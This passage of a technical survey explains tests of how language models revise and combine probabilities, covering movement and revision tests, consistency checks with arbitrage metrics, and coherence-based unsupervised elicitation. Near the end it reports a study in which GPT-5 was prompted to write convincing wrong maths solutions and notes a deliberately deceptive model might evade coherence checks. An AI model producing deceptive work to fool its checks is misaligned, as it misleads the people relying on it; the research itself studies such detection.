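The movement test, which Akke and colleagues applied to language models, compares the sum of squared changes in a belief p with the fall in its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Suppose a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and back to 0.5. The movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but uncertainty has not fallen, because it is 0.25 at both the start and the end. One such path can be rational, since two pieces of news can cancel out. But if most of a forecaster's paths look like this, the forecaster keeps revising its beliefs without learning anything.

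The test follows from the martingale property. For a single step from b to c, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(c − b)² − [b(1 − b) − c(1 − c)] = (2b − 1)(b − c).

A rational forecaster at b expects b − c to be zero, so the whole expression averages zero. It is positive when a belief moves in the direction of 0.5 and negative when it moves away from it. In the example, the step from 0.5 to 0.7 contributes nothing, so all of the 0.08 comes from the step back.

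The movement test is therefore closely related to M. When first estimates average 0.5, as in the worked example, the average excess movement over one step is −2 × M × the variance of the first estimates. This is −0.04 for B and +0.16 for D, so D fails this test too, and C passes again. Noise has the same effect as before, since errors with a variance of 0.01 add 0.02 to the excess at every step. A forecaster who always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 passes, even though the move is entirely predictable, because the factor 2b − 1 is zero at b = 0.5.

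The advantage of the movement test is that it can use a long series of beliefs about a single question. If the series ends with the outcome, uncertainty ends at zero, so a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 should expect a total movement of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that this forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. A belief that went from 0.5 to 0.7 and back 26 times would exceed that threshold. There is no corresponding test for too little movement on one question, because a rational belief can approach certainty in many tiny steps.

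The test can also find faults in a calibrated forecaster. Suppose a forecaster receives a new clue every day, each correct 75% of the time, and always reports 75% for the side the latest clue favours. Events given 75% happen 75% of the time, so the reports are calibrated. But the forecaster ignores all earlier clues, so its belief keeps swinging between 25% and 75%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large datasets. The first had 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Measurement error could explain this only if reports of a 50% belief had an error of about 13 percentage points (one standard deviation), which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. The excess also appears to be a lasting trait of individual forecasters. Among people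 who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came much closer to the standard. They moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, or 1.2% once very small trades were left out. An algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little, even though they were well calibrated. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to people's wage expectations, which moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty.

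An average can hide opposite errors. Betfair's prices overreacted early in matches and underreacted later, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found a related pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, with people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. A language model's errors could cancel in the same way and produce a reassuring score, so a test should report results for weak and strong evidence separately.

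### Correlated revisions

Economists have long tested whether forecasters use information efficiently by checking whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next, a test William Nordhaus proposed in 1987. If a forecaster that raises its estimate of next year's growth in March tends to raise it again in June, it probably did not take full account of the news in March. A positive correlation between successive revisions therefore suggests underreaction, while a negative one suggests overreaction, as when a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and back.

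The test needs at least three estimates, but the outcome can serve as the third. In the worked example, this gives a fairer result than M. D's first revision is +0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other, and its second, from final estimate to outcome, averages zero in both. The first revision doesn't predict the second, so D passes. B lowers its estimate by 0.1 in the first group, where the outcomes then average 0.1 above its final estimate, and the reverse happens in the second group. The slope of the second revision on the first is −1, so B fails. A forecaster with a bad first estimate can still pass if it corrects the error in one step. If D had taken two steps, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, its revisions would have been positively correlated.

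Noise is a bigger problem for this test than for M. An error in the middle reading raises one revision and lowers the other. For a forecaster whose belief never changes, independent errors of equal variance N give the measured revisions a covariance of −N and the first revision a variance of 2N, so the slope is −0.5 however small the errors are. A tester can avoid this by taking two independent readings of the middle belief and using a different one for each revision.

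Beliefs near 0 or 1 also usually move less than those near 0.5, so the variance of belief changes is unequal. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a simple correlation test that didn't account for this rejected perfectly rational forecasters 67% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Standard errors that allow for unequal variances largely solve the problem. The variance formula in He and colleagues' proof also assumes equal variances, so their significance tests would be safer with the same adjustment.

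With that adjustment, the revision test was much worse than the movement test at detecting forecasters who gave new evidence somewhat too much weight. On 100 series of beliefs, the revision test detected them 14% of the time and the movement test 62%. Augenblick and Rabin expect the revision test to do better when a forecaster overreacts and then corrects itself at the next step.

### How language models revise beliefs when given evidence

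Experimenters can avoid the problem of miscalibrated first estimates by letting the model generate its own evidence. Falck and colleagues did this in 2024 with models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. In one experiment, a model saw 50 flips of a biased coin and then generated further flips itself. These flips contain no new information about the coin, so the model's average prediction should be the same for the next flip and for a much later one. The test works even if the model is wrong about the coin, because the model's own probabilities produce the new data.

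Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. More of them failed over 100 flips, but failures over longer sequences are weaker evidence because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each flip has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences, and still found clear violations in other tasks. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test. In a task about patients' symptoms and diseases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. All these models are now several generations old.

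*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's belief updates with the updates its own probabilities imply. In one example, the researchers measured the probabilities a model gave to Shakespeare and Jane Austen being a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker expressed a preference for social observers. They also measured how likely the model thought a fan of each author would be to make that remark. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of these last two probabilities is the factor by which the odds between the authors should change.

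Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between actual and expected changes was between 0.48 and 0.74 for the models Imran and colleagues list, and it was generally higher for larger models. This correlation measures only whether the changes are in proportion, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of actual on expected changes, which should have been 1 but was between 0.30 and 0.48.

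They interpret the low slopes as under-updating, but say the cause is unclear. Noise may be partly responsible, since random errors in the expected changes flatten the slope even if the model updates correctly. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same correlation to games in which a model must infer, for example, what kind of strategy its opponent is using. In early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did. Updating got worse as the games went on. If a test measures only stated beliefs, what looks like poor reasoning may therefore be partly a failure to report beliefs accurately.

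*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) removes the uncertainty about first estimates by supplying them. In its ProteinWorld test, a model has to identify which of several classes a protein belongs to. The classes are invented so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about proteins. The model receives a starting probability for each class and the rules that connect classes to experimental results, then chooses experiments and updates its beliefs as the results arrive. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same starting probabilities and results, which gives an exact standard for every update.

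Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and remained consistent over more than ten results. When the problem had no exact solution, models that could run code came close to the right answer. Current models can therefore do the arithmetic of updating beliefs very well.

This is compatible with the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found in reasoning models, because the task did not state how likely each result was under each hypothesis. The models had to judge the strength of the evidence themselves, as they must with most news about the real world. Their errors probably came more from that judgement than from the calculation. One way to test this is to ask a model in advance how likely each piece of news is and what it would believe after hearing it, then check whether the answers average to its present belief.

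## Consistency checks on logically related forecasts

A consistency check tests whether a model's probabilities for logically related questions obey the rules of probability. Asking a model in advance what it would believe after each piece of news is one example. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning, the tester can tell before election day that at least one number is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automated test out of ten such checks.

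### The ten checks

The starting questions were 242 from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All settled between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, for example by negating a question or joining two with "and". Further model calls filtered out pairs of unrelated questions and sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasting model then answered each question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

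| Check | Rule | Does always saying 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | Yes |
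| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E) | Yes |

The expected evidence rule is the law of total probability, from which the martingale property also follows. Suppose a model gives the product launch from the earlier example a 60% chance and an encouraging trade report a 50% chance. It also forecasts that its probability for the launch would be 90% after an encouraging report and 40% after a discouraging one. Its expected later probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is 0.05 higher than its current probability. This violates the martingale property, and the tester can detect it from four answers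 given at the same time, without waiting for the report.

The check avoids one weakness of M. It uses the model's own probability of an encouraging report instead of how often such reports occur, so a model with a bad first estimate can still pass. But the check doesn't show how the model will update on real news. A model can forecast 90% when asked to suppose an encouraging report, then forecast 99% when the report arrives.

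### Measuring a violation as guaranteed profit

Models rarely give exactly the same number twice, so a useful test has to distinguish small violations from large ones. Paleka and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices at which the forecaster must trade. If the forecaster gives 0.5 for a win and 0.6 for no win, a trader can sell it a bet on each that pays £1 if correct. The trader collects £1.10 and pays out £1, whatever the result. This guaranteed 10p profit is called arbitrage.

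The trader could repeat this for ever if the prices never moved, so the arbitrage metric assumes a market in which trading changes the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The metric is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across the related questions.

For the pair 0.5 and 0.6, the best move is to about 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If the candidate doesn't win, the trader gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. The profit is about 0.01 either way. For a negation pair with probabilities a and n, the general formula is

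V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − n)) + √((1 − a)n)),

which is zero when a and n add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.1, but its violation is 0.057.

Their alternative, the frequentist metric, compares the violation with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. A set of answers fails if it is more inconsistent than this sampling error would plausibly explain, at 99% confidence. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 narrowly fails this test too.

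OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check, as measured by the arbitrage metric, on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites.

Inconsistency always reduces accuracy somewhat. Replacing 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.45 and 0.55 improves the pair's average Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not the candidate wins. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. In the worked example, C can give an event 10% and its negation 90%, which is as consistent as A's 30% and 70%.

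### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average consistency violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | News questions, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
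| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check did well throughout, and on the arbitrage metric only the double conditional check came close to it on both datasets. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails both checks. It assigns 0.5 to A, to B given A, and to "A and B", but "A and B" should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the violation is about 0.07. The same forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and expected evidence, because answering 50% to every question satisfies those rules. A model can therefore improve its score on many checks by hedging towards 50%, without knowing anything about the subject.

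Scores on Expected evidence, the check closest to the martingale property, predicted accuracy poorly under the arbitrage metric. The choice of evidence may be partly responsible. One published example is the question of whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. If E is almost irrelevant to A, all three probabilities for A should be nearly equal, and the check mostly measures whether the model repeats its answer. The result also depends heavily on the metric, since the frequentist metric gave a correlation of 0.77 on the same answers.

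Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50%, from the correlations. Including models that were bad at everything would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger. The exclusion was fair, but it required known outcomes, so a tester can't apply it to questions about 2040.

The sample was also small, with only 15 set-ups before the exclusions, and several were the same model with and without a prompt to reason. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.80.

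General ability probably explains much of the link, as a stronger model is likely to be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that Brier scores also correlated with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks on the arbitrage metric.

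### Newer models

Separate checks can miss inconsistencies that appear only when several answers are combined. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to find them all. The theorem states that betting against a set of probabilities can guarantee no profit if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them. A computer can search every combination of bets with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. If it finds no guaranteed profit, no other consistency test on the same answers can find a fault.

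*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of a share's returns and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the range that combined them, which should have had their sum, 0.7833. A bettor who divides one unit of bets equally among the three events is guaranteed a profit of 0.011, a third of the gap between 0.8167 and 0.7833.

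The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of models by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 correlations because it covers more models and uses a complete measure of consistency. But the questions were all of one narrow kind, general ability may again explain the correlation, and some models' training data may have included the returns they were forecasting.

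Consistency also depends on how the tester asks the questions and obtains the probabilities. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased its inconsistency, in some cases tenfold. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation violation of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B using the probabilities of its first token, and 0.122 using its stated numbers. A ranking of models by consistency is therefore only meaningful if the tester questions them all in the same way.

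A comparison within one model removes differences in general ability between models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, made such comparisons for seven recent models, using the law of total probability. In one item, a model reads conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with each source's track record. It then gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy

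0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This has the same form as the expected evidence check, but Potash selected items in which the hidden fact makes a real difference. The items are fictional, so the correct probabilities are known exactly.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one calculated from the parts by less than 2 percentage points on average. The other models were less consistent. Potash reworded some questions to test whether the inconsistencies were stable. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's remained under every wording.

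Within every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Harder items probably also increase both the gap and the error. The gap is still a useful warning when no outcome is available, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

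### Whether making forecasts consistent makes them accurate

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by correcting their inconsistencies with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the system generates related questions, asks GPT-4o-mini for all the probabilities, and calculates the consistent probabilities to which the arbitrage trader would move them. It then returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If GPT-4o-mini gave 0.5 for a win and 0.6 for no win, the system would return about 0.45 for a win.

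One adjustment doesn't make the system fully consistent, because it adjusts each forecast against that question's own set of related questions. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive paraphrases, adjusting neighbouring pairs changes the first forecast to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so they still differ. The experimenters therefore applied the adjustment up to four times. The table shows the results on news questions before adjustment and after four rounds.

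| Adjusted on | Violation of that check, before and after | Conditional check after | All ten checks after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved consistency on the check it targeted, but its effects on other checks and on accuracy were unreliable. The negation adjustment removed almost all violations of the negation rule, but it doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The expected-evidence adjustment improved both accuracy and overall consistency, but the accuracy gain came entirely from the first round and may be due to averaging several forecasts, which usually reduces random error.

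These results don't contradict the guaranteed improvement from correcting an inconsistent pair, because that guarantee covers the average over all the related questions. The forecast for the original question can still get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

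Accuracy can also improve while a consistency check gets worse. Paleka and colleagues published a set of 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028, for which nobody can yet compute a Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied these checks to a small model before and after training on the outcomes of news questions. The training made the model's forecasts more accurate and reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall, including by 75% on the "and" check and 18% on expected evidence. Violations on negation rose by 46%, so a tester who had used only that check would have concluded that the training had failed.

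Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy and consistency together. They had GPT-5.1 forecast ForecastBench questions along with generated variants, such as a question's negation or a version with a lower threshold. A smaller model then revised each probability using all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. This model had been trained on the outcomes of earlier questions, with a penalty for inconsistency. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the three kinds of inconsistency they measured by 83% to 90%.

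Simpler methods were less effective. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question, with no attempt at consistency, improved it by 6.6%. An untrained model that reconciled the forecasts made them fully consistent but 4.0% less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on that reasoning.

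## Mutual predictability between one model's answers

A consistency check works only if the tester knows how the questions are logically related. Many beliefs are connected more loosely. For example, someone who thinks that lying is harmful will probably think the same of cheating in exams, although neither belief implies the other. Mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, uses a language model to estimate which answers go together.

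### The formula and its loophole

The tester shows the model a set of questions with their answers, hides one answer, and records the probability that the model gives to it. After doing this for every answer in turn, the tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

mutual predictability = Σ ln P(answer i, given question i and all the other questions and answers).

The best possible score is 0, which requires the model to be certain of every hidden answer. Apart from its sign, this is a log score with the model's own answers in place of the outcomes, so the formula doesn't take into account whether those answers are true.

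Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparison, in both directions, between cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. A sensible model would label the four claims false, true, false and true. Suppose it gives these labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 when each is hidden in turn. The score is then

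ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.7 = −0.79.

Now suppose that all four labels are "true". A model that sees three claims labelled "true" will probably give a high probability to the fourth being "true" as well. If it gives each hidden label a probability of 0.95, the score is 4 × ln 0.95 = −0.21. That score is better, even though two of the four labels must be wrong.

Wen and colleagues add simple logical constraints to exclude such labellings. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. The full score is mutual predictability multiplied by a weight, initially 50, minus the number of contradictions. In the example, the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the all-true labelling loses 4 points, but its total of about −14 is still higher than the sensible labelling's −40. Wen and colleagues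 likewise found that maximising the full score left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

The constraints don't show which side of a contradiction is right. Labelling the claims true, false, true and false also satisfies the constraints. That labelling scores worse only if the model has learned that honesty is usually less harmful than lying.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

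A thousand true-or-false claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, searches for a good one in small steps:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
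3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the changes if the full score has improved. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.
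6. Return to step 2.

The last rule lets the search escape from early mistakes. At the start, the search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 points, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 21%. On average, the search needs two to four steps per claim.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label training examples from three datasets. TruthfulQA contains correct and incorrect answers to questions that people often get wrong. The GSM8K task is to decide whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct, and the Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on the labels and measured its accuracy on new examples.

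| Dataset | Before training | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K are correct. Those for Alpaca come from one human annotator per example, so a method without human labels could beat them.

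ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to make it fail. The model had to pick the better of two poems, and the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. Labels that followed this rule would be perfectly consistent with each other, but the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. ICM can only elicit a concept that the model already connects with the task.

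The good results are weaker evidence for mutual predictability than they first appear. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One method has the model label some claims, uses these labels as examples when it labels more, and removes contradictions after each round. Using the resulting labels as examples in a prompt gave 83% to 100% of the improvement that correct labels gave. Even random labels gave 53% to 93%, probably because any examples make the task clearer. None of these methods computes mutual predictability, although reusing labels as examples probably raises it indirectly.

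Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA constraint leaks information about the correct labels. It requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when both are correct or both are wrong, and a tester can't apply this rule without knowing the correct labels. If the model recognises one answer as wrong, the rule can reveal the labels of the others. This doesn't affect GSM8K or Alpaca, whose constraints use no correct labels. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct labels would not have known when to stop.

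### Free-text answers

ICM compares a few possible labels for each claim, which is impossible for essays. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* therefore replaces ICM's search with a simpler method, in which a model repeatedly rewrites each answer, using its answers to the other questions as examples. The study also scores finished answers, using a fixed judge model to make the predictions. Models with higher scores tended to have higher ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The study calls the correlation surprisingly strong and reports that neither the type of question nor the length and style of the answers explained it, although length could have affected the scores because a longer text has a lower total probability.

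The choice of judge made a large difference. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were the best judges, and larger ones agreed more closely with the LMArena ratings. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to give answers people like, were the worst, and larger ones agreed less. Models trained to reason fell in between. The study's explanation is that pretraining and reasoning training aim at truth, while instruction tuning aims at preference, so a larger instruction-tuned judge has more capacity to learn irrelevant features such as style. This is a little odd, because LMArena ratings are themselves based on people's preferences, and a judge that had learned those preferences might be expected to match the ratings better.

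*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ordering of judges, with Qwen3 models judging eight models' answers to open-ended research questions. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the comparison between judges is tentative.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to truth than a popularity rating. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, as well as solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. The judge was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to check the mathematics. It assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it scored each solution separately. Qiu and colleagues then measured how far the joint probability of about five solutions to related problems exceeded what their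 separate probabilities implied. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. However, GPT-5 was deceptive only because the prompt told it to be, and a model trained to deceive might keep its solutions consistent with one another.

Free-text answers can also become easier to predict by sounding alike. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time after seeing its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked this example partly because the effect was so clear, and they report that two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

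### When coherence favours truth

The main argument for these scores is that facts constrain one another. A false answer may look plausible alone, but it tends to fit badly with answers to related questions, because any true answer among them could contradict it. Unrelated errors also often contradict one another, which true answers never do.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set. To compute it, the model predicts the first answer alone, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. For mutual predictability, the model instead predicts each answer from all the others.

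The most coherent set of answers is the one most likely to be entirely right, but it may contain fewer right answers on average than another set. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Of the other 70%, who never use mayonnaise, half have mustard on burgers and, independently, half have ketchup on chips. The most coherent guess about a stranger is mayonnaise on both, which has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. But mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time, so guessing that pair gets 0.7 answers right on average, while guessing mayonnaise on both gets 0.6.

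Unlike coherence, mutual predictability can give a perfect score to a very improbable set of answers that imply one another. In the example, mayonnaise on both has a perfect mutual predictability of 0 because each answer guarantees the other. This would still be true if only 1% of people used mayonnaise, but coherence would fall from ln 0.3 = −1.2 to ln 0.01 = −4.6.

Coherence penalises an improbable story only once, however many answers follow from it. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives a conspiracy theory a 1% chance of being true. Once the first answer endorses the theory, each of the other 19 follows with a probability of 0.99. The probability of the whole set is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.8%. If the true answers are only loosely connected, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, their joint probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. The conspiracy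 theory's answers are therefore about ten times as probable as the exact set of true answers, even though the model gives the theory only a 1% chance of being true.

Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model was trained on enough text to make most coherent falsehoods improbable. For this to work, they say, the true answers must be more coherent, as scored by the model, than a typical set of answers drawn from it, but the truth need not be the most likely answer to every question. They acknowledge that the search may settle on a coherent falsehood if this condition fails.

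They also prove a guarantee for a procedure that looks for answers that are coherent and also agree with N labelled examples. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 1.44 − 2 × (coherence of the true answers in bits).

Coherence is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2. The guarantee is stronger when the model can predict the true answers more easily, which is a reason to use a model that has learned from as much text as possible. But the guarantee is very loose. If there are 100 questions and the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.7, the coherence of the true answers is about −51 bits. At 95% confidence, the formula then guarantees an accuracy above zero only if N is at least 218, more than twice the number of questions. Qiu and colleagues stress that their results concern the worst case. Their claim that coherence alone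 can work about as well, without any labelled examples, is a conjecture.

Experiments with small models suggest that language models favour correct answers only when the false answers in their training data are inconsistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares training data in which all the false answers follow one rule with data in which they follow several. With one false rule, models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in 47% of pairs. The figure was below 50% because the false answers were shorter, and larger models did no better than chance either. With more false rules, the figure rose by 43 percentage points, although the correct answers' share of the total probability did not rise. Correct answers ranked higher more often because the false answers' share was now split among more alternatives.

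A large model also contains many coherent points of view. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey questions with the opinions of a particular country or American political group. They then gave a model these labels as examples and tested how well it predicted the group's answers to other questions. It was 81.9% accurate for the political groups and 71.7% for countries, compared with 81.0% and 71.2% when the labels came from the real survey. ICM can therefore produce Democratic or Republican answers from the same model, depending on the group named in the prompt. The survey questions are mostly about opinions, but the method would have the same difficulty choosing between sets of answers to any factual question on which large groups hold consistent and opposing beliefs.

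In the same experiment, Mahbub and colleagues separated coherence from accuracy by randomly changing some of ICM's labels, which made the set less coherent but kept the share of correct labels the same. Predictions based on the changed labels were about eight points less accurate on both surveys. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect on their own datasets. Coherent examples make it clearer which pattern the model should follow, which helps when that pattern is the one the tester wants.

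### Features that stand out more than truth

In most of the datasets where ICM did well, truth or quality was the most obvious difference between the answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another difference is more obvious. Instead of ICM, they tested reusing a model's labels as examples, which takes less compute, and several methods that search the model's internal activity for a direction that separates true claims from false ones.

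In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the two answers at random and said in the prompt that a professor had given it. This gave no information about which solution was right, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. This suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on how much a feature stands out to the model.

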